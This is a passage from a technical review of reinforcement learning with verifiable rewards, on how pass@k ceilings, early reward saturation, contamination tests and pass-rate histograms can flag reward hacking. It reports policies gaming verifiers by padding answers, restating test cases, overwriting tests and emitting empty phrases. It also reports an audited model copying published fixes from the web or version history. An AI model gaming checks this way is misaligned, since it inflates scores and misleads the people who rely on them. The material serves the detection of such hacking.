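### Evidence for a ceiling

Yue and colleagues compared open models with RLVR-trained versions of them on mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but on the mathematics benchmarks the base models overtook them when each model had tens or hundreds of attempts per problem. On AIME 2024, the trained 7-billion-parameter model solved 19 problems, all among the 23 that its base model solved. On a stretch of about 50 coding problems, the trained model solved 20, and the base model solved 19 of those.

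They also trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and measured both quantities that the check needs.

| Checkpoint | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, held-out problems | Pass@256, held-out problems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| Step 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| Step 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
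| Step 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Pass@1 on the training problems more than quadrupled but ended about 25 points below the base model's pass@256. After step 150 it rose by another 16 points, compared with 3 points on held-out problems, so much of the later gain was probably specific to the training problems. With 128 prompts per step and 8 rollouts per prompt, the policy had attempted each training problem about 230 times by step 450, so it had nearly as many chances to find an answer as the base model has in pass@256.

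Smaller studies have found similar results. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) sampled 256 responses per question from two small Qwen models before and after training, and found that pass@k stayed flat or fell slightly on both training and test problems. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that the trained model got right but the base model got wrong with its single most likely answer. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts.

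Some of the base model's successes may be luck. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed uniformly at random would solve about 64% of the problems at least once in k = 1,024 attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) therefore proposes counting only problems on which at least a fraction τ of the attempts are correct. That measure is too strict to set a ceiling on reward, because at τ = 0.1 it would exclude the 30 prompts with p = 0.02, which training can legitimately improve.

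Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved, to check whether those answers were lucky guesses. On a school mathematics benchmark, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and on AIME for 5 of 6. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted an attempt as a success only if the answer was correct and an LLM judge found the reasoning sound. By that standard, a trained 32-billion-parameter model beat its base model at every k up to 1,024 in their main comparison.

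Counting lucky answers therefore raises the ceiling and hides some exploits, but if they are excluded, honest training may exceed the lower ceiling. Wen and colleagues also prove that GRPO favours sound reasoning, assuming that sound reasoning passes the verifier more often than unsound reasoning. That assumption fails when an exploit always passes.

### What the theory supports

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, describes the natural target of RLVR as the base model with its rejected responses filtered out. Li and colleagues use this filtered model as their inheritance baseline. It always passes on prompts with p above zero and has no responses left on prompts where p is zero, so its mean reward is the share of prompts with p above zero. That share is the limit of pass@k as k grows, and it equals 0.70 in the worked example.

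However, Dymetman assumes that the base model gives every possible response some probability, as language models do in principle. Then p is never zero on a prompt that has a correct answer, and with unlimited attempts the ceiling is 1 for any set of solvable problems. The check therefore depends on the practical claim that training can't find correct answers that the base model misses in a few hundred attempts.

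Real training also tends to narrow the policy more than filtering would. A 0/1 reward gives the same score to a policy that repeats one accepted response and to one that still produces all of them. A KL penalty favours the filtered model in theory, but a real network may not be able to match it exactly. In Dymetman's toy example, when the penalty is small enough, a policy that passes 98% of the time but is far from the filtered model scores higher on the training objective than one that passes 93% of the time and is close to it.

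Narrowing on one prompt doesn't lower pass@k on that prompt, because pass@k depends only on the total probability of passing. The losses that Yue and colleagues observed must come from effects between prompts. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) models these effects by treating the policy as the same mixture of strategies for every prompt. Training shifts weight towards strategies that succeed more often on average.

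For example, suppose strategy A always solves 60 of 100 prompts and strategy B always solves the other 40, and the base model uses each half the time. Its pass@1 is 0.50 and its pass@8 is 0.996. If training leads the model to use A 90% of the time, pass@1 rises to 0.58 but pass@8 falls to 0.83, because the model now rarely tries B.

Liu proves that when each strategy is the only one that solves some of the prompts, every gain in pass@1 lowers the success rate on at least one prompt. Showing that the base model overtakes the trained model at large k requires a further assumption, that the base model's hardest prompts can be solved only by strategies with below-average success. The trade-off can disappear when one strategy works on nearly every prompt, because that strategy can take weight from more specialized ones without lowering the success rate on any prompt.

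The shared mixture is a strong assumption, because a language model reads the prompt before it answers. It could learn to use A on the first 60 prompts and B on the rest, which would raise pass@1 to 1 without lowering pass@k on any prompt. Liu shows that if each prompt had its own policy, no prompt's success rate would fall under idealised training. Real models lie somewhere between sharing one mixture across all prompts and having a separate policy for each.

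Liu trained no models and describes the comparison with published results as only indicative. In those results, GRPO's lead over Qwen2.5-7B on one benchmark shrank from 14.9 points at k = 1 to 3.0 at k = 64, and the base model was 0.8 points ahead at k = 256. On another benchmark the curves didn't cross. The theorem also can't show that a ceiling exists, because it assumes that training only reweights a fixed list of strategies, so a prompt that none of them solves stays unsolved.

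### Runs that went past it

The clearest recent counterexample is *AUXSPEC* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), which trained models to turn descriptions of programming problems into formal specifications in Lean, a language for writing and checking proofs. It first fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B on 19,492 examples, then applied reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned model is the fair baseline because the question is what reinforcement learning added.

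On 300 held-out problems, the fine-tuned model solved 85.7% within 256 attempts, and the model after reinforcement learning solved 96.3%. The model after reinforcement learning reached 88.2% within only 8 attempts. Both models solved 256 of the problems, the model after reinforcement learning alone solved 33, the fine-tuned model alone solved 1, and neither solved 10.

The fine-tuned model was still improving at k = 256, but each doubling of k added less, with gains of 5.8, 4.3 and then 2.7 points. If the gains keep shrinking at a similar rate, the fine-tuned model will level off at roughly 90% to 93%, below the trained model.

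The graders may have accepted some bad specifications, but probably not enough to explain the gap. Each specification contains two versions of the condition for a correct output, one for proofs and one that a computer can run on test cases. Wang and colleagues proved that the two versions agreed for 99.2% of the accepted outputs from the models trained by reinforcement learning. Experts confirmed 90 of 100 sampled outputs. The trained model also scored much higher on a separate benchmark with its own reference specifications. The sample of 100 is weak evidence about the 33 problems, since a problem counts as solved if even one of 256 attempts is wrongly accepted.

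Partial credit may explain how training got past the ceiling. Wang and colleagues gave intermediate rewards to attempts that passed some of the checks. In 37% of the groups for specification writing, no attempt passed every check, but the intermediate rewards distinguished better from worse attempts in 88% of those groups. Sun and colleagues used partial credit to similar effect on factory puzzles that their base model had never solved in 128 attempts.

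A check on average reward would not have flagged this honest run, because the trained model's pass@1 was 65.7%, below the fine-tuned model's pass@256 of 85.7%. The prompt-by-prompt check would have flagged some of the 33 problems that only the trained model solved, depending on how often it solved each one.

Longer training can also take a policy past the apparent limit. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, argue that the two sides of the dispute describe different stages of training. At first, training mostly reinforces good moves the policy already makes often. The probability of a better but rarer move barely changes because the policy rarely samples it. Once the common moves are near their maximum, their growth slows. When the policy then samples the rare move, that move earns more than the group average and starts to become more common.

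Yao and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model and cite earlier work in which prolonged training produced solutions that the base model had seemed unable to find. They count the boundary as expanding when the probability of a correct action passes 1/k. At k = 256, a rise in a prompt's success rate from 0.05% to 1% therefore counts as expansion, although the base model could already solve the prompt about once in 2,000 attempts.

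Other results are weaker evidence against a ceiling:

- In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, 2,000 further steps after an apparent plateau raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% with any answer format accepted. This shows real improvement, but not that the base model would have failed in many attempts.
- *Table-R1* (2025) reports higher pass@k after training on questions about tables, but only up to k = 32, where base models in other studies had often not yet caught up.
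- *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports gains at k = 256, but with guidance from a teacher model, which can introduce methods that the base model lacks.
- Some runs on synthetic arithmetic have beaten the base model's best of 16 attempts, but 16 is a small number.

### When the leaky verifier also sets the ceiling

The check fails if the training verifier also grades the base model's attempts and accepts hacks. Suppose that, in the worked example, the base model writes a working exploit in 0.5% of its attempts at the 30 prompts it can't solve. Within 256 attempts at each, the verifier will mark 72% of those prompts, or about 22, as solved. The measured ceiling rises from 0.70 to 0.92, so the reward of 0.85 no longer looks suspicious.

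Raising k makes this worse, because the many attempts needed to find rare honest solutions also turn up rare hacks. In the LeetCode environment with overwritable tests, the untrained model overwrote or tried to overwrite the tests in 0.09% of its responses. If every attempt worked and the attempts were spread evenly across prompts, the model would get at least one hack past the verifier on 21% of otherwise unsolvable prompts at k = 256 and on 60% at k = 1,024.

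An experiment by Wang and colleagues shows how large the distortion could be. They removed the LLM judges from the reward of their 9-billion-parameter model and kept the test cases. The policy learned to restate the given test cases as the specification. Around step 150, 84.7% of the policy's training specifications passed the weakened reward, but its pass@1 on held-out problems under the full checks was 20.0%, down from 35.8% at step 100.

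Specifications that merely restated an answer or an algorithm made up 1.9% of the held-out samples at step 50 and 58.8% at step 150. If the base model had produced them at the 1.9% rate on every problem, and the weakened checks had accepted them all, its pass@256 would have been about 99%. A training reward of 84.7% would have been below that limit.

The remedy is to grade the base model's attempts more strictly than the training rollouts. This is more practical than grading strictly throughout training, because the engineer does it only once and can concentrate on prompts with few passes. In the worked example with the 0.5% exploit, 256 attempts at each of the 60 harder prompts would produce about 190 accepted responses, few enough to read. Yue and colleagues did something similar when they read the correct answers to problems with pass rates below 5%.

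With a strict ceiling, wrong answers that the training verifier accepts count towards the reward but not towards the ceiling. In Zhang's study, weak tests alone raised the reward by 8.37 points, although the errors didn't spread during training. A reward slightly above a strict ceiling may therefore show that the verifier accepts wrong answers without showing that the policy has learned to exploit this.

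### When a breach is strong evidence

Reward above the ceiling is the strongest evidence of hacking when the run is short, the reward is 0/1, the ceiling was strictly graded and k is in the hundreds. If a run visits each prompt three times with 16 rollouts each, and the base model's success rate on a prompt is 0.1%, the chance of even one success in those 48 attempts is under 5%. If such a run starts to pass half of the prompts that the base model failed in all 256 attempts, it can't have learned most of them by finding and reinforcing a rare solution to each. It must have learned something on other prompts that carried over, and an exploit that works everywhere is a leading candidate, especially if the newly solved prompts have little in common.

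Reward above the ceiling is weak evidence of hacking when the base model is new to the task, as in the factory puzzles and the Lean specifications, or when the run is long, gives partial credit or includes a teacher's solutions. It is also weak evidence when k is small or the base model was failing on format. In those cases, the model could plausibly have passed the ceiling by learning honestly, so the newly solved prompts are worth inspecting but don't establish that anything is wrong.

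A reward below the base model's success rate over many attempts is weak evidence that a run is free of reward hacking. In the GRPO run by Yue and colleagues, an exploit could have added 24 points to the final training reward and still left it below the base model's pass@256.

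## Why does reward sometimes reach its ceiling early?

Reward may reach its ceiling early because the tasks are too easy, the model has memorised the answers, the verifier accepts nearly everything the policy writes, or the answers are available inside the training environment. Only the last two causes give the policy something to exploit. Comparison with the base model's pass@k may flag an early ceiling, but it doesn't identify the cause.

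### Tasks that were easy from the start

When the tasks are too easy, the pass rate is high at step 0 and GRPO soon runs out of groups to learn from, because a group gives no learning signal when all its rollouts get the same reward. For a prompt with a pass rate of p, all 16 rollouts get the same reward with probability p¹⁶ + (1 − p)¹⁶, which is 0.003% at p = 0.5, 19% at 0.9, 44% at 0.95 and 85% at 0.99.

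Training can also lose its signal while reward still has room to rise, because the trainer learns nothing from a group of answers that all get the same score. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained models to explain why an access-control policy allows or blocks an action. Their control runs used the exact true quality of each explanation as the reward, so the verifier had no loophole. On real public policies, where one or two facts usually settled the decision, the model scored 0.759 before training. In 85 of the 150 steps, every explanation in the group got the same score and the trainer skipped the update. On the synthetic policies of their main experiment, that happened in only 11 steps of one control run and 24 of another.

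The starting pass rate can also make tasks look harder than they are. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, applied reinforcement learning to snapshots of OLMo-2, an open 7-billion-parameter model whose developers published checkpoints from throughout pretraining. The tasks were freshly generated arithmetic word problems, so the model can't have memorised them. A snapshot from the end of pretraining solved 2.5% of held-out problems. After 500 steps with correct rewards, it solved 82% on average, with individual runs ending between 61.5% and 90.5%. Two other snapshots both started at 3.5%, but their best runs reached 8.5% and 55%.

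A steep climb from a low start can therefore happen without reward hacking, and the starting score doesn't predict such a climb well. Even if the main reward reaches its ceiling without hacking, an exploit of another reward component can still spread later in the run, as in Prime Intellect's experiments.

### Memorised answers

A model that has already seen the training problems with their answers only has to learn to put those answers where the verifier checks for them. The answers are correct, so the verifier should accept them, and the model isn't exploiting anything. But the reward overstates the model's ability, because the model would fail on new problems of the same difficulty.

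The evidence comes from a debate about a strange result in *Spurious Rewards* (2025). Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on competition-style mathematics, replacing the verifier with increasingly useless substitutes. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 competition problems. Correct rewards raised accuracy by 29.1 percentage points. Giving each rollout a reward of 1 or 0 by coin toss raised it by 21.4 points, and rewarding only answers that matched a known wrong answer raised it by 24.1. Most of the gains came within the first 50 steps.

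The effect rarely appeared in other model families. Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed flat or got worse when trained with random or incorrect rewards. Correct rewards also clearly outperformed the other rewards on AIME 2025, a competition held after all the models' training cutoffs. The other rewards changed Qwen's accuracy there by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

Shao and colleagues think training amplified a useful habit from pretraining. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing Python code that it never runs. Its accuracy on MATH-500 was 60.9% when it did this and 28.0% when it didn't. The share of answers with code rose from 65% to over 90% during training, even under useless rewards.

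Wrong or random rewards could also have helped if the model already knew the answers. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reasoning or Memorization?* by giving the model the first 60% of each problem's text, with no instructions, and letting it continue. They then checked whether it reproduced the missing 40% word for word and whether its continuation contained the right answer.

| Model and benchmark | Reproduces the missing text exactly | Right answer from 60% of the problem | Right answer from the full problem |
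| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 54.6% | 53.6% | 72.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 21.2% | 30.8% | 67.6% |
| Llama3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 3.8% | 2.4% | 1.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, LiveMathBench | 0.0% | 2.0% | 7.0% |
| Llama3.1-8B, LiveMathBench | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The version of LiveMathBench in the table came out after the Qwen2.5 models, and on it the ability to complete truncated problems disappears. The contrast between AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 is similar. Averaged over 16 samples, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 18.3% of the AIME 2024 problems when given the full text and 14.2% when given only the first 40%. On AIME 2025, it solved 6.9% from the full text and none from the first 40%.

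The Llama base model's 2.4% on truncated problems in the table is a poor baseline, because the model could hardly answer the full problems either. Its instruction-tuned version solved 43.6% of the full MATH-500 problems and 15.0% of the truncated ones, which suggests that a model can sometimes guess the rest of a problem or that Llama has memorised some of them too. Reproducing the missing text is stronger evidence of memorisation than answering correctly, because a model is unlikely to guess 40% of a problem word for word.

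#### Problems that nobody could have memorised

Wu and colleagues then built a set of problems called RandomCalculation. A program combines whole numbers from 0 to 100, and their fractions, squares and cubes, into random arithmetic expressions of 1 to 20 steps. Exact answers often have many decimal places, so an all-or-nothing reward would almost never be 1. The team instead used

r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1),

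where a is the model's answer, b is the correct one and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If b is 100, an answer of 100.2 earns 0.899 and an answer of 105 earns 0.475.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately on 700 five-step problems and 700 ten-step problems, keeping 300 of each for validation. With correct rewards, the score rose steadily and passed Max@16, the best score among 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains that faded as the problems got longer, and inverted rewards quickly destroyed performance. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct stayed below its own Max@16 even with correct rewards.

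Wu and colleagues conclude that random rewards helped on MATH-500 because they led the model to retrieve memorised answers. Their explanation relies on clipping, which limits how far one GRPO update can move a token's probability. With the usual limit of 20%, clipping blocks further decreases once a token has fallen more than 20% below its old probability, and further increases once it has risen more than 20% above it, but still allows moves back. A token with an old probability of 0.5 can reach both limits, 0.4 and 0.6, so random pushes mostly cancel. A token at 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping can block its decreases but never its increases. Random rewards would then make already likely tokens, such as those of a memorised answer, more likely still.

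Much of the gain has a simpler explanation: the official chat template lowered the untrained model's score, as in the tests by Liu and colleagues. Without the template, the untrained model solved 72.2% of MATH-500. The random-reward run by Shao and colleagues ended at about 70.8% (49.4 + 21.4), which is no better than the untrained model did with a plainer prompt. Training with correct rewards reached about 78.5%. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in seven popular reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised ones. Most of the papers had under-reported the starting score, and in quite a few cases the trained model did worse than the untrained model did with proper prompting.

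#### Is memorisation the whole story?

A later paper, *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), disputes that contamination explains all the gains from random rewards, and reports similar gains in the Llama and QwQ model families. It also argues from a mathematical bound that clipping gives no useful learning signal under random rewards and mainly makes the policy more deterministic. In its explanation, random rewards do less damage to a stronger model because it writes fewer wrong answers that chance can reward.

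Mao and colleagues found gains from random rewards on problems that can't have leaked. One OLMo-2 snapshot from mid-training, a later stage with more task-focused data, started at 13.5% on the synthetic word problems and gained an average of 26.8 points over eight runs. Four of those runs produced nearly all of the gain, ending between 59.0% and 77.5%. Across the 12 mid-training snapshots, the average effect ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded +10 points in only three.

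In another experiment, Mao and colleagues kept the training prompts' instruction to solve a math problem and give the answer in a set format, but replaced the problem with random tokens. In the best of 32 runs, accuracy on real held-out problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they also removed the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. Since neither the prompts nor the rewards contained any answers, the model must have become better at using what it had already learned. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement could be as superficial as a more reliable way of generating answers.

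*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports the memorisation account with a different kind of evidence, taken from the internal layers of Qwen models. The hypothesis is that training with useless rewards switches the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

The dispute over why random rewards work doesn't weaken the evidence that Qwen2.5 models have seen much of MATH-500, which is enough to make their scores on it unreliable. It also doesn't show that contamination saturated any particular run. With random rewards, the training reward stays near 0.5 and only the separately measured accuracy rises. Memorising a benchmark inflates evaluation scores, but contamination makes the training reward reach its ceiling early only if the model has memorised the training problems.

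#### When to test for contamination

Engineers should therefore run the truncation test on both the training prompts and the benchmark before reinforcement learning starts. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers deliberately contaminated a 3-billion-parameter model with benchmark problems. LiRA, a standard detection method, initially told contaminated problems from clean ones with an average AUROC of 91.49% (100% is perfect and 50% is guessing). After 280 steps of reinforcement learning, it was close to guessing.

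Benchmark problems can also contaminate reinforcement learning by ending up among the training prompts. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) found that existing detectors did little better than chance on such cases. They look for text to which the model assigns unusually high probability, but reinforcement learning doesn't train the model to reproduce its prompts. Comparing the model's accuracy on the benchmark with its accuracy on newly written problems of the same type and difficulty avoids this limitation, because it doesn't rely on traces of the text.

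### Verifiers that accept nearly everything

A lax verifier can make reward reach its ceiling as quickly as easy tasks can. Arunkumar and colleagues experimented with policies like the rules that decide whether an AI agent may use a tool. Each decision depended on ten features, such as the tool, the user's role and any earlier violations. The model had to name the features that determined the decision, and the true reward was high only if it named those and few others.

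The team damaged the verifier in seven ways and trained a 4-billion-parameter model against each version for 150 steps, while the exact grader scored the same rollouts in the background. The model started each run with a true reward of 0.731 on held-out policies. The table shows one run for each of six verifiers.

| Verifier used in training | Training reward at step 150 | True reward on held-out policies | Steps without learning signal | Features cited, start → end |
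| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact grader | 0.932 | 0.838 | 11 | 5.3 → 3.9 |
| LLM judge | 1.000 | 0.865 | 26 | 5.3 → 4.2 |
| Outcome-only: checks only "allow" or "block" | 1.000 | 0.714 | 137 | 6.2 → 4.6 |
| Sufficiency: checks that the cited features settle the decision | 1.000 | 0.667 | 68 | 6.0 → 7.5 |
| Recall-only: checks that no deciding feature is missing | 1.000 | 0.692 | 75 | 6.1 → 7.4 |
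| Outdated policy: one rule missing | 0.619 | 0.875 | 16 | 5.0 → 3.3 |

Four of the runs ended with a training reward of 1.000, and their true rewards ranged from 0.667 to 0.865. The run with the lowest training reward had the highest true reward in the table. The exact grader's second run reached 0.905, so the differences among the top three are within the normal variation between runs.

The outcome-only verifier's reward reached 1.000 almost at once because every rollout already had the right decision. It gave no learning signal in 137 of the 150 steps. The true reward hardly moved because the verifier did not reward better explanations, not because the policy had found an exploit. A repeat with different software ended at 0.999, with no learning signal in 113 steps.

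The sufficiency verifier caused real reward hacking. If a few features determine a decision, a longer list that includes them does too, so the model learned to pad its lists. Late in training, one explanation cited eight features when only three mattered. On held-out policies, this verifier gave an average reward of 0.940 while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. In a second run, the true reward fell to 0.639.

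Ten further runs with other software, models and settings reproduced the direction of this result but found a smaller effect. The policy always ended with a lower true reward when trained with the sufficiency verifier than with the exact grader, and the gap exceeded two standard errors in seven of the runs. The gaps were between 0.017 and 0.096, compared with about 0.218 in the original runs, and five attempts to explain the difference failed. All the models were small, and all the tasks were of one kind.

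#### Testing the verifier before training

Arunkumar and colleagues also tested each verifier without training anything. For 60 situations, they wrote explanations of known quality (good, partial, padded and wrong) and measured how often the verifier preferred the worse of two, counting a tie as half. The outcome-only verifier did so 50.4% of the time, no better than chance, and the sufficiency verifier 20.8% of the time. In a similar audit on the training policies, the LLM judge's rate was 9.0%. These results, together with a short pilot run to see how often reward saturates, indicated which kind of failure to expect.

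An easier version is to send the verifier responses that should obviously fail. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of verifier errors, several of which found that some LLM judges accept responses with almost no content. In one study, Llama-3-70B marked single symbols and stock opening phrases as correct answers 80.6% of the time on average, compared with 14.6% for GPT-4o and 6.0% for OpenAI's o1. When researchers trained a policy against a judge with this weakness, 94.26% of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". In another study, five of ten training runs on mathematics collapsed completely within about 170 steps, mostly into empty answers.

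A verifier that passes such a test can still fail later in training, because the policy's responses change. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier whose rejection rate for wrong answers fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing them got stronger.

### Answers inside the environment

Even a strict verifier can't distinguish a solution the policy worked out from one it found. Coding tasks based on public software projects are especially vulnerable because someone has already fixed the bug, and the fix may be on the web or in the project's version history. Zhipu AI and Xiaomi both caught their policies retrieving fixes during training.

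An audit by Cursor suggests how common this can become, although it examined an evaluation, not a training run. Cursor sells a coding tool and its own model, Composer 2.5, which competes with the model it audited, Claude Opus 4.8. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain describes how an automated auditor read 731 attempts by Opus 4.8, at its highest effort setting, on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software repair tasks. The auditor saw each task and the model's full record of actions, but not whether the attempt had passed.

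In 57% of the attempts, the model found the published fix or the corrected file on the web and copied it almost word for word. In another 9%, it extracted the fix from the version history that came with the task. The model had retrieved the fix in 63% of the successful attempts.

Cursor then repeated the evaluation in a sealed environment. It deleted the version history before the model started, restored it only for scoring, and blocked network access except to approved sources of software packages. Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point.

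The share of retrieved fixes is a poor guide to how much the score was inflated. If the audited attempts are typical of those behind the 87.1% score, about 55 of those points (63% of 87.1) came from attempts that retrieved the fix, yet sealing the environment lowered the score by only 14.1 points. Opus 4.8 could apparently solve about three quarters of those tasks without looking up the fix, unless the sealed environment left other ways to get it or the model had memorized some fixes in training.

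Cursor has an interest in the result, because it competes with Anthropic and recommends benchmarks built from private code, such as its own. However, Cursor's model had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro, which makes a biased audit less likely. The rates also depend on the conditions. Telling the model to work without stopping increased attempts to cheat, and Cursor used copies of the tasks from before the benchmark's maintainers removed future version history.

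The audit can't show how quickly retrieval would raise reward during training. The rise would probably be quick, because looking up the fix is a single habit that works on many tasks, and Li and colleagues found that such habits spread more easily than narrow ones. Reward would also stay high on held-out tasks from the same source, because their fixes are public too.

### Which test identifies which cause

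These tests can all be positive in the same run, so finding one cause doesn't rule out the others. For example, a public coding task may be easy, memorised and available on the web.

| Cause of the early ceiling | What the run looks like | Test that identifies it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks too easy | The pass rate is high at step 0 or soon after, and many groups have identical rewards | Grade the base model strictly, accepting any answer format: it already solves most training problems, and does as well on newly written ones |
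| Memorised answers | The accepted answers are right, but accuracy is much lower on new problems of the same difficulty | Give the base model the first 60% of each training problem: it reproduces the rest and often gives the answer |
| Lax verifier | Training reward is near its maximum while a strict grader's score stays flat or falls | Send the verifier empty, wrong and padded responses before training: it accepts them or ranks them above better ones |
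| Answers in the environment | The rollouts contain web searches, reads of version history or searches for test files | Run the same policy in a sealed environment: its pass rate drops |

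## When should per-prompt pass rates split into two groups?

When the verifier gives only 0 or 1, a histogram of individual rewards has two spikes in every run, whether or not the model is reward hacking. Sarle's coefficient, a common measure of bimodality, is the squared skewness plus 1, divided by the kurtosis. For 0/1 rewards it equals 1, its highest possible value, at every pass rate between 0 and 1. A monitor that applies it to 0/1 rewards would raise an alarm from the first step.

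The histogram of pass rates across prompts does add information to the mean, but it also splits in ordinary training.

### Why a U-shape is normal

Pass rates can't go below 0 or above 1, so it is easier to work with the log-odds, x = ln(p/(1 − p)). A prompt with a pass rate of 50% has log-odds of 0, and one with 98% has log-odds of about 4. Suppose the log-odds follow a normal distribution across prompts, with mean 0 and variance σ². The density of the pass rates is then proportional to

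exp(−x²/(2σ²)) / (p(1 − p)).

The numerator is a bell curve, highest at p = 0.5. Dividing by p(1 − p) raises the density near 0 and 1, because a wide range of log-odds squeezes into a narrow range of pass rates there. To see which effect wins, take the logarithm of the density and differentiate with respect to x:

slope = (2p − 1) − x/σ² = tanh(x/2) − x/σ².

Near x = 0, tanh(x/2) is about x/2, so the slope is about x(1/2 − 1/σ²). If σ² is below 2, the density falls on both sides of p = 0.5 and the histogram has one peak. If σ² is above 2, the density rises on both sides until x/σ² equals tanh(x/2), so the histogram has two peaks with a trough between them.

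At a variance of 2, about a third of the prompts have pass rates below 20% or above 80%, which is not an extreme spread. Just above that variance, the split is too small to see. At 2.25, the trough is only 2% lower than the peaks. At 4, the peaks are at pass rates of 2% and 98% and are about twice as high as the trough.

Training tends to increase the variance of the log-odds because prompts improve at different speeds. If the variance starts at 1 and the speeds have a standard deviation of 0.02 per step, regardless of starting point, the variance after t steps is 1 + (0.02t)². It passes 2 at step 50 and reaches 5 at step 100. Pass rates also change slowly near 0% and 100%, where there is little difference in reward to learn from. Under the squared growth law, a pass rate that climbs from 1% to 99% spends only 12% of that time between 10% and 90%.

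The peaks also depend on average difficulty. With a variance of 4, the histogram has two peaks only if the median pass rate is between about 26% and 74%. If training on hard problems raises the median from 10% to 90% and the variance stays at 4, the histogram starts with one peak near 0, gains a second near 1, and then loses the first. A second peak that appears gradually in the middle of a run can therefore be part of normal learning.

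### The split in groups of 8 and 16

Engineers can only estimate a prompt's pass rate from the number of passes in its group of rollouts. With 16 rollouts, the estimate for a prompt with a true pass rate of 50% is typically off by 12.5 percentage points. A prompt with a true pass rate of 5% fails all 16 attempts 44% of the time, so the histogram bar at 0/16 includes many prompts that the policy can sometimes solve. At 95% confidence, a result of 0/16 is compatible with a true pass rate of up to 17%. A single batch of 32 prompts averages fewer than two prompts per bar, so its histogram is mostly noise.

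Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Pass-Rate Control*, counted passes in groups of eight attempts while training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on about 15,000 mathematics problems. They had already removed the problems the model solved at least 75% of the time. The table compares their counts with the counts that some simple distributions of pass rates would give.

| Distribution of pass rates | Groups with 0/8 or 8/8 passes | Groups with 3/8 to 5/8 passes |
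| --- | --- | --- |
| Every prompt at 50% | 0.8% | 71% |
| All pass rates equally common | 22% | 33% |
| Normal log-odds, mean 0, variance 12 | 49% | 17% |
| Measured | 51.3% | 18.6% |

A variance of 12, six times the threshold, reproduces the measured shares only approximately, since the measured groups come from many training steps, during which the distribution would have changed. The ordinary runs on three other Qwen3 models looked similar, and across all four models, between 48% and 60% of the groups contained only passes or only failures.

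### How filtering and task selection change the histogram

Many trainers discard groups with only passes or only failures, and some draw new prompts until the batch is full. This filter removes the two tallest bars from the histogram of passes per group. Among the remaining groups in Zhu and colleagues' run, on average about 15% have each of the counts 1, 2, 6 and 7, and about 13% have each of 3, 4 and 5. The filter changes the histogram from a deep U to nearly flat, although the policy is the same. Readers should check whether a histogram was logged before or after filtering.

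Task selection also affects how pass rates are distributed. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at frontier labs, smaller AI companies and startups that build training environments. Several wanted a minimum pass rate of about 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. One startup founder was wary of tasks with a 0% pass rate, which may be impossible, unless a second person had solved them without seeing the answer. Another interviewee suggested mixing tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, because some of the 0% tasks become learnable later. This interviewee said a task might be discarded at around 70%.

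At a pass rate of 2.5%, all 16 rollouts in a group fail two times in three, so tasks near the minimum still pile up at 0/16. Discarding tasks that reach a 70% pass rate removes most of the peak near 1. If a peak appears there anyway, the pass rates on its prompts must have risen since they were last measured. A minimum pass rate also doesn't guarantee that a task is solvable, because the few passes may be exploits. The interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of a task.

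Zhu and colleagues use a method called Prefix Sampling to move pass rates toward 50%, where a group contains the most pairs of one pass and one failure. A group of eight has 16 such pairs with four passes but only 7 with one pass. The policy restarts partway through one of its own successful attempts on problems it mostly fails, and partway through a failed attempt on problems it mostly solves. The trainer adjusts how much of the old attempt to reuse and updates the model only on the newly written part.

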